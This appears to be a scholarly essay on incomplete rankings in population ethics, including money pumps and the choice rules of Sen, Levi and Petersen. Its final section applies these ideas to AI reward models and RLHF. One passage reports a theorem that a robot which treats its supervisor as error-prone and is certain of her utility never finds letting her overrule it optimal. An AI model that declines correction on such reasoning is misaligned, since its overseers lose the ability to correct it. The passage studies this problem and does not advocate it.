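### Giving up Negative Dominance

Francis and Gustafsson offer an everyday counterexample to Negative Dominance. A new employer lets you choose between two packages. The first is $160,000 a year with 35 days of vacation. The second is equally likely to be $100,000 with 55 days or $200,000 with 5 days. You may be unable to rank the first package against either possible outcome of the second. But the second averages $150,000 and 30 days, which is worse in both respects, so if you value money and vacation in proportion to their amounts, it seems reasonable to prefer the first.

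They object that Negative Dominance reflects an "overall-ranking fetish", because it takes into account only whether one outcome is better than another overall, and not the considerations that make it better in some respect. Two considerations that don't settle any comparison between single outcomes may still settle a comparison between lotteries, because they add up differently across the possible outcomes. A defender of Negative Dominance could object that you will receive one package and never the average of two, but would then have to explain why averaging is acceptable when only money is at stake.

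Lederman had already found in the original paper that Negative Dominance conflicts with independence if the ranking has enough unranked outcomes. Lederman developed a consistent theory that keeps Negative Dominance and drops independence. Dropping independence does not help with the case of the artist and the banker, because that case does not use it.

Tarsney and colleagues describe a weaker substitute that keeps some of the principle's appeal. One lottery is better than another only if, on every admissible way of completing the ranking, some outcome of the first is better than some outcome of the second. These outcomes can differ between completions. The lottery p+ meets this condition, since at every critical level either the three people or Ida alone is better than a pair. They conjecture that the substitute is consistent with Personal Good when the number of outcomes is finite. It suits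 people who treat unranked pairs as indeterminacy between complete rankings. Someone who believes in genuine incomparability needs a further reason to care about completions she thinks are false. The reply from the job offer, which appeals to considerations instead of completions, may serve her better.

Rejecting Negative Dominance also means rejecting the state-by-state principle, which implies it. The philosophers who turn down the dollar in Hare's puzzle rely on that principle, so they would have to give up their view as well.

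### Giving up Personal Good

Egalitarians object to Personal Good for a separate reason. Suppose a coin toss will leave two people either both at 1 or both at 0. In an alternative, one of them ends up at 1.01 and the other at 0, and the coin decides which. Each person's prospects are slightly better in the alternative, so it is better according to Personal Good, even though it guarantees inequality.

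This does little to defend incomplete rankings. In the case of Ida, Jon and Kim, we can lower Jon's welfare in q from 6 to 5 and leave p unchanged. Personal Good then favours p, and an egalitarian has no complaint about p, because everyone who exists in it is at the same level whichever way the coin lands. The populations are still unranked with a critical range from 0 to 12, so the clash with Negative Dominance remains.

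A deeper doubt is whether a lottery can be good for anyone, since people benefit only from how their lives go, not from how they might have gone. Someone who takes this view can still accept that an outcome is better if it is better for some people and worse for nobody, but deny that the same principle holds for lotteries.

Personal Good also has strange implications when a lottery has infinitely many possible outcomes. In one example, groups of one, two, four, eight and so on people come into existence in turn, and after each group there is a one-in-three chance that no more will follow. One lottery gives everyone in the last group a welfare level of −1 and everyone before them a level of 1. The other lottery reverses these levels.

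Anyone who exists has a two-in-three chance of a good life in the first lottery and a one-in-three chance in the second, so the first is better according to Personal Good. But the last group always has one more member than all the earlier groups together, so total welfare is certain to be −1 in the first lottery and 1 in the second. If we rank outcomes by total welfare, every possible outcome of the first lottery is worse than every possible outcome of the second.

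This example involves no incompleteness, so Personal Good and Negative Dominance cannot both hold without exception, whatever we think about unranked pairs. The example seems to count more heavily against Personal Good, because in it Personal Good also conflicts with a much safer principle, that one lottery is better than another if every possible outcome of the first is better than every possible outcome of the second. Still, infinite cases cause problems for many principles that we continue to use in finite ones.

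### Whether lotteries can settle how outcomes compare

Both arguments derive conclusions about outcomes from principles about lotteries, which may seem the wrong way round. Whether an artist's life is better than a banker's seems to be a question about the two lives, and we should be able to answer it before we ask how to gamble on them. Lederman and colleagues compare these arguments to an attempt to prove that there are no infinite sets. Such a proof would assume that two sets are equally large if we can pair off their members, and that a set is always larger than any proper part of it. Both claims are attractive, but infinite sets can't satisfy both, and mathematicians revised the claims rather than reject infinite sets.

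The analogy is partly fair, but mathematicians had strong independent reasons to believe in infinite sets. The small improvement argument gives some reason to believe in unranked outcomes, though those who explain the apparent gaps by vagueness or ignorance will dispute it. If that reason is strong enough, the two results show that some principle about lotteries is false, but not which one. A government choosing between p+ and q would still need to know which principle to reject, because Personal Good requires it to count p+ as better and Negative Dominance forbids this.

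## Choosing between unranked options

A government that cannot rank two population policies may still have to adopt one of them. Sen's rule for such cases is to choose any maximal option, meaning any option that is not worse than any other available option.

### Maximal options that are never best

Levi (2006), in *Obligation and Permission When There Is a Second Best*, argues that Sen's rule allows too much. One example is a choice between (10,0), (0,10) and (4,4), where the numbers are scores on two objectives and any weighting of the objectives is permissible. All three options are maximal, since each beats each of the others on one objective. But (4,4) scores 4 on every weighting, and one of the other two always scores at least 5. No weighting makes (4,4) best, so Levi forbids it. His own rule, E-admissibility, allows an option only if it has the highest expected value on at least one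 permissible ranking.

Levi's example is a joint decision about the Iraq War. George most wants to stay the course and least wants to leave at once, and Tony has the opposite view. Both rank a phased withdrawal second. Suppose each man's favourite has a value of 1 and his least favourite 0. If both value the phased withdrawal at less than 0.5, Levi calls it "second worst" and rules it out, because every weighted average of the two views puts one of the extremes above it. If both value it at 0.5 or more, an equal weighting puts it at least level with the extremes, and they may choose it. Sen's rule allows the phased withdrawal in both cases.

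Levi's verdict depends on counting every weighted average of George's and Tony's views as permissible. If only the two men's own rankings counted, his rule would forbid even a compromise that both valued at 0.9, which is hard to believe. He defends the averages because they preserve every comparison the two men agree on.

The same disagreement arises with populations. Suppose that we accept a critical range from 0 to 12 and must choose one of three futures:

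| Future | Value at c = 0 | Value at c = 8 | Value at c = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 people at 20 | 200 | 120 | 80 |
| 20 people at 13 | 260 | 100 | 20 |
| 30 people at 12 | 360 | 120 | 0 |

Each future is unranked against the other two, so Sen lets us choose any of them. But at every critical level in the range, the future with twenty people at 13 has a lower value than at least one of the others, so Levi forbids choosing it. How convincing Levi's restriction is depends on why the futures are unranked. If each critical level represents a view that a reasonable person could hold, nobody with such a view would choose the twenty people at 13. If the futures are incomparable and no critical level is correct, it is less clear why a choice has to be best according to one of them.

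Sen's rule also differs from Levi's in that it only requires comparing options in pairs. Levi's rule allows (4,4) when the only alternative is (10,0), because (4,4) is better if the first objective has a weight below 0.4. It also allows (4,4) when the only alternative is (0,10), but not when both alternatives are available.

If the agent can toss a coin between (10,0) and (0,10), the rules give the same result in this example. As in the previous section, the expected-value rule ranks the toss above (4,4), so (4,4) is no longer maximal. Someone who accepts Negative Dominance would deny that the toss is better.

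### A money pump with three populations

When the only two options are unranked, Sen and Levi both allow either one. This can go wrong over a series of choices. Suppose planners are designing a settlement on an empty island. Nobody will live there until the plans are final, so no stage involves removing people who already exist. The critical range is again from 0 to 12.

| Future | People | Value at c = 0 | Value at c = 12 |
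|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 at 20 | 200 | 80 |
| A+ | 10 at 20 and 10 at 8 | 280 | 40 |
| A− | 10 at 18 | 180 | 60 |

In the first year, the planners can settle on A or move to a plan for A+. If they move, they can keep A+ or switch to A− in the second year. Each step is permissible, because A and A+ are unranked, as are A+ and A−. But if the planners take both steps, they end up with A−, which is worse than A at every critical level.

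This is a money pump, named after examples in which someone pays for a series of trades and ends up with a worse version of what she started with. Critical levels below 8 favour moving from A to A+, and levels above 10 favour moving from A+ to A−, so no single level favours both moves.

The planners could lose much more if the process continued. They could move from ten people at 18 to a plan that adds ten more people at 8, then to one with only ten people at 16, and so on. Each move would be between unranked futures, and after nine rounds they would have ten people at 2.

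### Three responses to the pump

The planners could settle every unranked comparison with one critical level, say 6. A, A+ and A− then have values of 140, 160 and 120, so the planners move to A+ and stay there. A complete and transitive ranking guides all their choices, and if they plan ahead, they will never end up with something worse than they could have had.

However, the planners must use the same critical level in their other choices. Suppose they must add either one person at −2 or three people at 3. The range leaves these additions unranked, but with a critical level of 6, the first changes the population's value by −8 and the second by −9. The planners must therefore add the person whose life is not worth living. They can still deny that this outcome is better, but they will always act as if the Sadistic Conclusion were true. A critical level of 0 would avoid this, but they would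 then have to choose 201 people at 1 over the ten people at 20.

Planners could instead refuse any future that is worse than one they have already turned down. Those who turned down A would then refuse A− and stay with A+. This stops the pump without completing the ranking, since they may still end up with either A or A+. But their choices now depend on the past. Another team that was never offered A may switch from A+ to A−, even though it faces the same two futures and agrees about how good they are. It is also unclear whose past choices count. A new government that takes office between the two years may see no reason to be bound by what its predecessors turned down.

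The planners could also pick freely at each stage and accept the risk of ending up with A−. If they tossed a coin each time, this would happen a quarter of the time. They could defend each choice separately, because neither option they chose was worse than the alternative. Still, they could foresee the possible loss, and A is better than A− on every critical level they take seriously.

### Gustafsson's case for complete preferences

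Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, concludes that rational preferences have no gaps. This does not mean that we must already have an opinion about every pair of options. We need only be disposed to reach a ranking if we compare them, as a calculator can add any two numbers without having stored all the sums. His argument, applied to the island, begins as follows:

1. It is irrational to end up with A− after knowingly turning down A.
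2. If a series of choices is irrational and the agent's beliefs and preferences are not, at least one of the choices is irrational.
3. Choosing A− over A+ is not irrational. A is no longer available, and the planners do not prefer A+ to A−.
4. So the irrational choice was turning down A.
5. Whether a choice is rational can't depend on what the agent will in fact choose later. So turning down A is irrational even if the planners go on to choose A+.

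It follows that people with gaps in their preferences must be cautious. They should not pass up an option if a later choice might leave them with something worse and can't give them anything better. Caution keeps the planners at A, but Gustafsson has designed another series of choices that exploits it. Here is a version with populations:

| Stage | The planners can settle on | Or they can |
|---|---|---|
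| 1 | 10 at 18 | Go on to stage 2 |
| 2 | 10 at 17 | Go on to stage 3 |
| 3 | 10 at 20 and 10 at 8 | Go on to stage 4 |
| 4 | 10 at 20 | Settle on 10 at 20 and 10 at 7 |

The planners reason backwards from the end:

- At stage 4, the two futures are unranked, so they might choose either.
- At stage 3, going on might therefore leave the second group at 7 instead of 8, and could not lead to anything better than settling. Caution requires them to settle.
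- At stage 2, they are in effect choosing between ten people at 17 and the population from stage 3. These are unranked, so they might choose either.
- At stage 1, going on might lead to ten people at 17 and could not lead to anything better than ten at 18. Caution requires them to settle on ten at 18.

But they could have had ten people at 20 by going on three times. The planners were free to avoid the loss in the earlier pump, but here they cannot avoid it if they are cautious.

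The obvious reply is that the planners can go on to stage 4 and choose the ten people at 20. They control their later choices, so they don't need to guard against them. Gustafsson answers that if neither choice at stage 4 would be irrational, the planners can't rely on their own rationality to rule one out. Being certain that they will follow some tie-breaking rule doesn't help either, because his argument for caution assumes nothing about what they believe. The rule would help only if breaking it at stage 4 were irrational, which would contradict step 3.

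*There are no coherence theorems* emphasises that the conclusions of money-pump arguments of this sort are not theorems, because they depend on substantive claims that may be false. Critics have challenged two of Gustafsson's claims in particular.

Rabinowicz rejects step 2. He models a person with gaps as undecided between several complete rankings. One ranking supports moving from A to A+ and another from A+ to A−, so neither move is irrational. But every ranking puts A above A−, so making both moves is irrational. Gustafsson objects that a requirement on the whole series could not guide the agent away from making both moves, because she would not be doing anything irrational at any moment. The objection has some force, since an agent can only decide what to do next. Seamus Bradley, in *Pick the sugar*, also argues that someone with incomplete preferences can choose rationally over time.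 He uses a puzzle about a diving holiday and a safari, and concludes that what we prefer is connected to what we may rationally choose in a less simple way than people usually assume.

### Petersen's rule

Sami Petersen rejects step 3. His rule in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) is a precise version of the policy of refusing anything worse than an option already passed up. It builds on a rule in Richard Bradley's *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* (2015), which excludes any option that is worse than another. Petersen's rule also excludes any option exactly as good as an excluded one. If the ranking is transitive, this addition changes nothing, because an option exactly as good as an excluded one is also worse than some other option, so Bradley's rule already excludes it.

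Petersen applies this test to whole plans and adds that, among the plans acceptable now, the agent must not choose one that was worse than another at an earlier stage. In the first island example, A− is worse than A from the outset, so the planners may not switch to it in the second year. In the four-stage example, having ten people at 20 is better than having ten at 18 or 17, and the larger population is better with its second group at 8 than at 7. The planners may therefore aim for either A or A+, and no longer have to accept a worse outcome out of caution.

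Petersen proves that an agent who follows this rule never ends up with an outcome worse than another it could have secured. The agent can reconsider at every stage, and any plan it accepts later will be one it would have accepted at the start. The result extends to uncertain outcomes as long as the probability of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards. A version of the rule in which the agent reasons backwards from the final choices does not need that restriction.

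Gustafsson would say that the planners commit the sunk-cost fallacy by letting an option they can no longer have affect their choice. But people who commit that fallacy usually accept something worse because of what they have already spent. Petersen's agent never does, since it considers the past only when its preferences leave the choice open. If it may settle such a choice by tossing a coin, it may presumably also settle it by considering the past. But this shows only that the planners may take the past into account. To reject step 3, Petersen needs the stronger claim that ignoring it would be irrational.

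### When one ranking fills every gap

Gustafsson's conclusion concerns an agent's preferences, so even if he is right, some outcomes might still be unranked in goodness. For example, if two futures are on a par in Rabinowicz's sense, it is permissible to prefer either one. Each person could then have complete preferences, even though nobody's would be the only correct ones.

Such a person breaks every gap in the same way, like the planners who always use a critical level of 6. The impossibility theorems then apply to her directly:

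1. Her choices follow a single complete and transitive ranking.
2. That ranking violates at least one condition of the theorem. She can't escape by adopting the weak forms of the conditions, because under a complete ranking they are equivalent to the strong forms.
3. A violation is a comparison between particular outcomes. If she has to choose between those outcomes, she will choose the one that the condition ranks lower.

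In the mere addition paradox, B contains twenty people at 15. At a critical level of 6, A, A+ and B are worth 140, 160 and 180, so she chooses B over A. At a critical level of 12, they are worth 80, 40 and 60, so she chooses A over A+ and rejects the judgement that adding worthwhile lives makes things no worse. Whichever complete ranking she uses, she will violate at least one of the three judgements in some possible choice.

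She may never face that choice. Nobody will ever have to choose between ten excellent lives and 10^100 mediocre ones. But some violations involve small numbers, such as the choice between one life at −2 and three at 3, and these might arise in practice.

The argument applies only to agents whose choices follow one complete and transitive ranking. It does not apply to someone who picks afresh each time, changes rankings between occasions, takes into account what she has already passed up, or follows Levi's rule, under which the choice between two options can depend on a third. If A and B are unranked, and so are A and A+, someone who picks freely may happen to choose A+ over A, B over A+, and A over B. She would then have acted on all three judgements in the paradox, which nobody with a single transitive ranking can do. But her way of choosing does not guarantee this, since she might just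 as well have chosen A over A+ and B over A.

A commenter on Petersen's post objects that his agent is not really an exception. Once the agent has selected a plan, the commenter says, it behaves as if it had complete preferences that favour that plan, so the gaps in its preferences disappear at the first step. Petersen replies that choosing a plan doesn't show that the agent preferred it, since the agent might choose differently if offered the same plans again. The commenter is right that a single series of choices may look exactly like those of an agent with a complete ranking. But the theorem requires one ranking to fit all the choices the agent would make, and Petersen's rule does not guarantee that such a ranking exists.

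When an agent meets options it had not considered, its past choices can narrow its later ones more than it could have foreseen. Petersen proves a limit on this narrowing, which depends on how many options are unranked against one another, so some gaps in the agent's ranking always remain.

### From better outcomes to permissible choices

The theorems so far are about which outcomes are better. In *The Paradoxes of Future Generations and Normative Theory*, Arrhenius (2004) asks whether they also apply to theories of what we ought to do, or whether, as some people believe, they disappear once we stop ranking outcomes. The answer depends on how we translate the theorems' conditions into conditions on what we ought to do.

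Take the four populations from his theorem: P has ten people at 100, Q has ten at 101 and a thousand at 1, R has 1,010 at 2, and S has 1,010 at 3. If each condition tells us what it would be wrong to choose, we get:

- It is wrong to choose R if S is available (Egalitarian Dominance).
- It is wrong to choose Q if R is available (Inequality Aversion).
- It is wrong to choose P if Q is available (Dominance Addition).
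- It is wrong to choose S if P is available (Quality).

Someone who can choose any of the four options will act wrongly whatever she does. This version of the conflict does not assume that betterness is complete or transitive, or even that there is such a relation. We could avoid the contradiction by accepting that sometimes every available option is wrong, but most people think a moral theory should always permit at least one option.

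The prohibition on choosing P is the easiest to give up, because few people think we have a duty to create extra people with lives barely worth living. Suppose we may choose either P or Q when only those two are available. Then only P is permissible when all four populations are available.

This is an advantage over the theorem about goodness. In that theorem, transitivity and the other three conditions together implied that P is better than Q, which contradicted even the weak claim that Q is not worse than P. Here we get a contradiction only if we add the principle that when we must choose P over S, S over R, and R over Q, we must also choose P over Q. That principle is hard to deny if our duties depend only on how good the outcomes are. But someone who thinks our duties also depend on what else we could have done, or on who could complain, may reject it.

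Giving up that principle exposes the planners to the money pump again. They may move from P to Q. If they judge each pair separately, they must then move from Q to R and from R to S. Suppose the Quality condition also makes it wrong to choose S over ten people at 99. The planners must then move to those ten people, who are worse off than the ten at 100 in P. As before, an agent can avoid this by looking ahead or remembering what she has passed up, but then her choices no longer depend only on the two options she is choosing between.

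We could also weaken Quality so that it allows but does not require us to choose P over S. We get this result if we leave P and S unranked and follow Sen's rule. The conditions are then consistent, but we are allowed to create a vast population of barely good lives when we could have created a small, excellent one. This is a version of the Repugnant Conclusion about what we may choose rather than which outcome is better.

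Nebel raises this objection to Bader's view, on which populations of different sizes are always unranked. In one world, ten billion people have excellent lives. In a second world, the same people and ninety billion others suffer great agony for fifty years so that some further number of people can have lives barely worth living. Nebel argues that Bader's view permits choosing the second world if that further number is large enough, even though Bader adds a separate rule against creating miserable lives.

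Allowing the choice of any maximal option has a similar result with a critical range from 0 to 12. Suppose we can either have ten people at welfare level 20, or put those ten and ninety others at −50 and add 5,201 people at 1. At a critical level of 0, the first population has a value of 200 and the second a value of 201. At 12, the first has a much higher value. The two are therefore unranked, and Sen's rule allows us to choose the second, in which a hundred people are in agony. Levi's rule also allows this, because the second population is best at a critical level of 0. Many people who could accept that neither population is better would not accept that we may choose either.

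### Picking and committing

Sen's rule treats a choice between unranked options much like a choice between tied ones. Chang thinks this is a mistake if the options are incomparable. We have sufficient reason to choose either of two equally good options, so we can "pick" one. But she thinks that if two options are incomparable, we have neither more reason to choose one nor sufficient reason to pick either. We can only "plump" for one, which she regards as acting outside practical reason. Gustafsson holds an intermediate view, that choosing either of two unranked options is neither rationally permitted nor irrational.

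Chang suspects that Sen's rule is attractive because we confuse it with the rules of a limited domain, such as law or chess. The law does not regulate how often people brush their teeth, so they may legally brush twice or three times a day. But practical reason applies to everything we do intentionally, so nothing can be justified merely because practical reason has no rule against it.

Chang is right that the last step, choosing among the maximal options, is arbitrary, but it seems too strong to conclude that the whole choice is. A maximal option can be justified over every option it beats, even if nothing justifies choosing it over the other maximal options. Buridan's ass, for example, has reason to choose either haystack over starving, even if it has no reason to choose one haystack over the other.

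In *Commitments, Reasons, and the Will* (2013), Chang proposes that when options are on a par, we can commit ourselves to one of them and thereby create a reason to choose it. Sartre's student might commit himself to his mother, and her needs would then give him a reason he would not have had if he had merely tossed a coin. Andersson and Herlitz similarly suggest that gaps in a ranking leave room for people to shape their identities, or to choose what best fits their earlier decisions.

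Commitment could also supply the explanation that Petersen's rule lacks. If the planners commit themselves to a larger settlement when they turn down A, they have a reason to keep A+ in the second year. Switching to A− would then be a mistake because of their commitment, rather than because A used to be available. Planners who picked A+ without making a commitment would have no such reason to keep it.

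It is less clear that commitment can justify decisions about other people's lives. The student is deciding what kind of son or citizen to be, whereas the planners are deciding who will exist and how well they will live. If the planners commit to putting a hundred people in agony at −50 so that 5,201 people can have lives at 1, the hundred could hardly accept that commitment as a justification. Chang holds that commitment can create reasons only when the options are already on a par, so a defender could deny that these two populations are on a par. But a critical range can't distinguish this pair from A and A+, since it leaves both pairs unranked in the same way.

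The planners must also decide how general their commitment is. If they commit to a critical level of 6 in every choice, they have adopted a complete ranking and must add the life at −2 instead of the three at 3. If they make a new commitment each time, the theorem does not apply to them, but whether an island has ten people or twenty will depend on which commitment its planners happened to make.

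## Building AI objectives that leave outcomes unranked

The island's planners had to decide what to do about the gaps in their ranking. Most AI systems that learn from rewards don't face this decision, because their objective assigns each outcome a single number. Any two numbers are either equal or one is greater, so the objective ranks every pair of outcomes or counts them as tied. If such an objective compares populations, or combines many people's rankings into one, the impossibility theorems apply to it directly, just as they apply to anyone who fills every gap in a ranking.

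The objection to single scales of value is older than language models. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) cites Chang's work from the 1990s and later AI researchers, including Eckersley and Vamplew. It gives the example of choosing between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. Someone may find neither option better, and a single reward number can't record that. The paper also cites experiments by Cettolin and Riedl (2019) and by Nielsen and Rigotti (2023) as evidence that people have such gaps in their preferences. Rewards with several components, or utilities given as intervals, could represent these gaps, but they are of little use if the training data never contain any.

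### How a forced pick becomes a preference

Developers often adjust language models through reinforcement learning from human feedback. Annotators compare two answers and pick the better one. Developers train a reward model to predict these picks, then train the language model to give answers that the reward model scores highly. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) object in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* that annotators usually cannot report that two answers are incomparable.

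Suppose that A is a thorough but blunt answer, B is a short and tactful one, and A+ is A without its spelling mistakes. Annotators can't rank A or A+ against B, so they pick at random, but most of them notice that A+ improves on A. The usual reward model assumes that the chance of picking x over y is 1/(1 + e^(r(y) − r(x))), where r is the reward. If annotators compare each pair equally often, the best-fitting rewards give these predictions:

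| Comparison | How often annotators pick the first answer | Prediction of the reward model |
|---|---|---|
| A+ and A | 90% | 76% |
| A+ and B | 50% | 64% |
| B and A | 50% | 64% |

The reward model scores B between A and A+, although annotators showed no preference between B and either of them. With such data, the rewards rank answers by their overall share of wins, much as the Borda count ranks candidates. Further training will then favour A+ over B.

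A single person can produce misleading data without making any mistake. Benavoli and colleagues imagine someone who judges options by two utilities. When she has to choose between options she can't rank, she takes a weighted average of the utilities, but the weight varies a little each time. Suppose the weight on the first utility averages 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.05. On average, (11,0) is worth half a point more than either (10,0) or (0,10). She always picks (11,0) over (10,0), because it is at least as good on both utilities. By their formula, she picks it over (0,10) only about 68 per cent of the time.

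If we assume that a person supervising a robot has a single utility, reversals in her choices look like errors, which affects whether the robot accepts her supervision. Benavoli and colleagues prove that if the robot treats her as error-prone and has no uncertainty about her utility, letting her overrule it is never its best action. If she may instead report that she can't rank the options, no other action is better than letting her decide. This doesn't show that deferring to her is better than acting alone, since the robot may not rank the two.

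They also simulate learning from such reports. A person with two utilities picks one or more options from each set. From 100 of these choices among 60 options, a statistical model recovers the shape of both utilities, but only up to any rescaling that preserves their order, so the data contain no exchange rate between them. A ranking built from these utilities alone would leave every trade-off unranked, including those that almost everyone would find easy.

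### The Identification Problem

Wang (*AI Agents and Hard Choices*, 2025) argues that today's AI agents can't tell when two options are unranked because they work by optimising. He calls this the Identification Problem. Many agents optimise a weighted sum of their objectives, which scores any option as better than, worse than or equal to any other. For example, the software that plans a self-driving car's path combines safety, comfort, progress and energy use into one cost, with weights that engineers tune in test scenarios.

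Using a weighted sum may also exclude options. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) notes that some options on the Pareto frontier are not optimal under any weighted sum. One of these is (4,4) in the earlier choice between (10,0), (0,10) and (4,4), so an engineer who tried every weighting would never select it.

Other systems report the whole Pareto frontier. Wang describes researchers who simulated hundreds of policies for allocating donated livers in the United States. They compared total deaths, regional inequality and transport distance, removed every policy that another beat on all counts, and left the final choice to policymakers. That is useful, but two options can both be on a frontier for very different reasons:

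- With weights from 0.4 to 0.6, (10,0) and (0,10) are unranked.
- If 0.5 is the only acceptable weight, the same two options are equally good.
- With weights from 0.4 to 0.6, (100,0) is clearly better than (0,1).

In each case, neither option is at least as good as the other on both objectives, so the frontier contains both. Wang's example of a clear preference is preventing the Holocaust over eating a piece of cake. How often an agent picks each option doesn't help either, since an even split may come from a tie or from uncertainty.

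These cases don't show that optimisation itself is the obstacle, because the agent lacked information about which trade-offs are acceptable. If we apply the same Pareto comparison to the options' values under the acceptable weightings, instead of to the raw objectives, it gives the right answer in all three cases. For example, if the weight on the first objective is 0.4 or 0.6, (100,0) is worth 40 or 60 and (0,1) is worth 0.6 or 0.4, so the first option now wins under both weightings.

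### Three consequences

Wang thinks the Identification Problem causes three kinds of trouble, one of which he calls blockage. Suppose ethicists agree that fairness and efficiency both matter and that no exact weighting of the two is correct. A system with exact weights can't match their view. Theories that rank everything, such as pure utilitarianism or a strict order of priority among principles, avoid the difficulty, but few people want to build AI systems on them.

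"Blockage" overstates the problem, because a weight of 0.5 agrees with every comparison on which all the weights from 0.4 to 0.6 agree. Its only error is to rank pairs on which those weights disagree, such as by placing (11,0) above (0,10). One extra ranking may do no harm, but a system that advises millions of people will push them all in the same direction. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues worry about systems that steer people towards particular careers or social arrangements before those people have formed a preference.

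The second trouble is untrustworthiness. If Sartre's student had found his decision easy, we would suspect that something was wrong with him, and Wang thinks we may feel the same about a machine that never finds a choice hard. The student's hesitation is evidence that he cares about both his mother and his country. What a machine's hesitation would show is much less clear, and a developer could train a system to express hesitation without changing how it chooses. Wang concedes that people have long relied on ordinary software that never hesitates. Untrustworthiness seems the weakest of his three points, because we can check directly whether a system's choices are acceptable.

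The third, unreliability, is that the same choice in the data can have different explanations. Someone who chooses Lisbon over Barcelona for a holiday may prefer Lisbon, may have picked it arbitrarily, or may have found the choice hard and then talked herself into a preference. Wang doubts that adding an "incommensurable" button would solve this, because few people can reliably distinguish incommensurability from indifference or uncertainty. Relying on a small group of experts who can make this distinction would be undemocratic.

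We may be able to learn more from choices than Wang allows. Suppose someone has a single scale of value but can't detect differences of one point or less, a model that Benavoli and colleagues also discuss. She can't choose between options worth 0 and 0.9. If we improve the first option to 1.1, she prefers it to the original but still can't choose between it and the one worth 0.9. This looks like a gap in her ranking, although she has only one scale. A further improvement that she can detect would raise the first option above 2.1, and she would then prefer it to the one worth 0.9. So if she still can't choose after two detectable improvements, a failure to notice small differences on a single scale can't explain it. With weights from 0.4 to 0.6, (10,0) stays unranked against (0,10) through four improvements of one point each. The test requires several comparisons for each pair, and it can't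 rule out ignorance, as the two sealed jars of coins showed.

### Ranking only when every reward model agrees

Wang's proposed remedy is an ensemble of reward models that each weight the objectives slightly differently. The system ranks one option above another only if every model does. He takes the idea from Hájek and Rabinowicz, who compare the permissible rankings to members of a jury. In the terms used here, the ensemble is a set of rankings, one from each reward model.

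Suppose an assistant is choosing a holiday and scores each city for value for money and for architecture. Barcelona gets (5,8). Lisbon starts at (8,5), and then a cheaper flight or hotel raises its value-for-money score. One reward model gives value for money a weight of 0.4, and the other gives it 0.6.

| Lisbon's scores | Lisbon and Barcelona at 0.4 | Lisbon and Barcelona at 0.6 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
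| (8,5) | 6.2 and 6.8 | 6.8 and 6.2 | Unranked |
| (9,5) | 6.6 and 6.8 | 7.4 and 6.2 | Unranked |
| (10,5) | 7.0 and 6.8 | 8.0 and 6.2 | Lisbon is better |

Both models rank Lisbon at (9,5) above Lisbon at (8,5), but they disagree about whether either version ranks above Barcelona. The ensemble therefore reproduces the small improvement test, though a larger improvement makes the models agree.

A narrower spread of weights leaves fewer pairs unranked. With 0.45 and 0.55, for example, Lisbon at (9,5) beats Barcelona. Wang says that the weights should reflect the range of permissible trade-offs, but doesn't say who decides the range. If developers set it, they make a moral decision for everyone who uses the system. If ethicists set it, Wang's complaint about small groups of experts applies to them too. Using every weighting that anyone in the population accepts would give each person a veto,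 just as the strong Pareto rule gives one person a veto against 999 others. Excluding extreme weightings would require a reason for putting the limit at 0.4 rather than 0.39, and people who doubt that there is a precise weighting may also doubt that there is a precise limit.

The ensemble also eliminates almost all ties. If two weightings both give two options the same value, the options must have the same score on each objective. A slightly faster route home and a slightly prettier one could therefore never be exactly equally good. Wang wanted a system that could distinguish gaps from ties, but this one would treat nearly every tie between different options as a gap.

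If the reward models learn from data, they may disagree because each has learned something different by chance. Such disagreement reflects uncertainty, which Wang insists is different from incomparability. Standard methods for robust optimisation assume that some set of weights is correct but unknown, while his ensemble assumes that no set is correct. Both kinds of disagreement look the same, and to separate them, the models would have to share their scores for each objective and differ only in the weights. Wang offers the ensemble as a conceptual proposal and does not test it, but he expects it to be slower and more expensive than a single model.

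### When training reverses a unanimous preference

A trained reward model may rank answers wrongly even when there is no disagreement about which is better. In *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) study reward models that learn from written principles such as helpfulness and harmlessness. They treat each principle as a voter that compares answers. If every principle ranks one answer above another, the model should give that answer the higher reward, which is Arrow's weak Pareto condition applied to reward models. Ge and colleagues (2024) had shown that a reward model can violate this condition even when training finds the rewards that best fit the comparisons.

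A simple case with one principle, based on theirs, shows how this can happen. Each answer has two features, and its score under the principle is the second feature plus a tenth of the first.

| Answer | Features | Score under the principle | Approximate reward after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | (1, 0) | 0.1 | 1 |
| b | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| c | (−0.01, 0.01) | 0.009 | −0.01 |

1. The principle ranks a first, c second and b third, and training uses all three comparisons.
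2. The reward is also a weighted sum of the two features. Training may choose the weights, but their squares must add up to one.
3. Answer a differs from the other two almost entirely in the first feature, and by a large amount. Answers b and c hardly differ at all.
4. Training therefore puts nearly all the weight on the first feature, which gets both comparisons with a right and reverses the order of b and c.

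The limit on the weights seems artificial, but disagreement between principles can have a similar effect. If one principle favours x and another favours y, a large difference in reward between x and y fits one comparison very badly, so training keeps such differences small.

Hollender and Kraiczy prove that reversals can still occur with more flexible reward models, including polynomials of any fixed degree and, given suitable limits on their parameters, neural networks that have one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two. Two principles are enough to produce a reversal, one with two thirds of the weight and the other with a third. For simple weighted sums, Hollender and Kraiczy can rule out reversals under idealised conditions, in which the comparisons point equally in all directions and cover equal distances. Even then, the reward may contradict a consistent majority of the principles.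 All these results are theorems about constructed cases, so they don't establish how often reversals happen in real reward models.

This failure doesn't depend on whether the ranking is complete. A weighted sum of the principles themselves, with positive weights, gives a complete ranking and never reverses a unanimous preference. Leaving some answers unranked wouldn't prevent the failure. If every reward model in an ensemble were trained on the same lopsided comparisons, they might all produce the same wrong ranking, and the unanimity rule would keep it. Wang's ensemble avoids this only if it applies positive weights to reliable scores for each objective.

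### Looking for gaps in trained systems

A language model can already describe a choice as hard and list the considerations on each side. Wang doesn't count this as identifying an unranked pair, because the model may only be predicting what people would say. He also concludes that no experiment he reviews on language models as decision-makers shows a model identifying incommensurability. Experiments modelled on behavioural economics assume that every choice reveals either a preference or indifference, so their results could not show a gap in the ranking. Others test which value prevails when a model faces a moral dilemma. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl et al., 2025) examines cases in which principles conflict, but principles can conflict even when one option is clearly better, as the frontier example showed.

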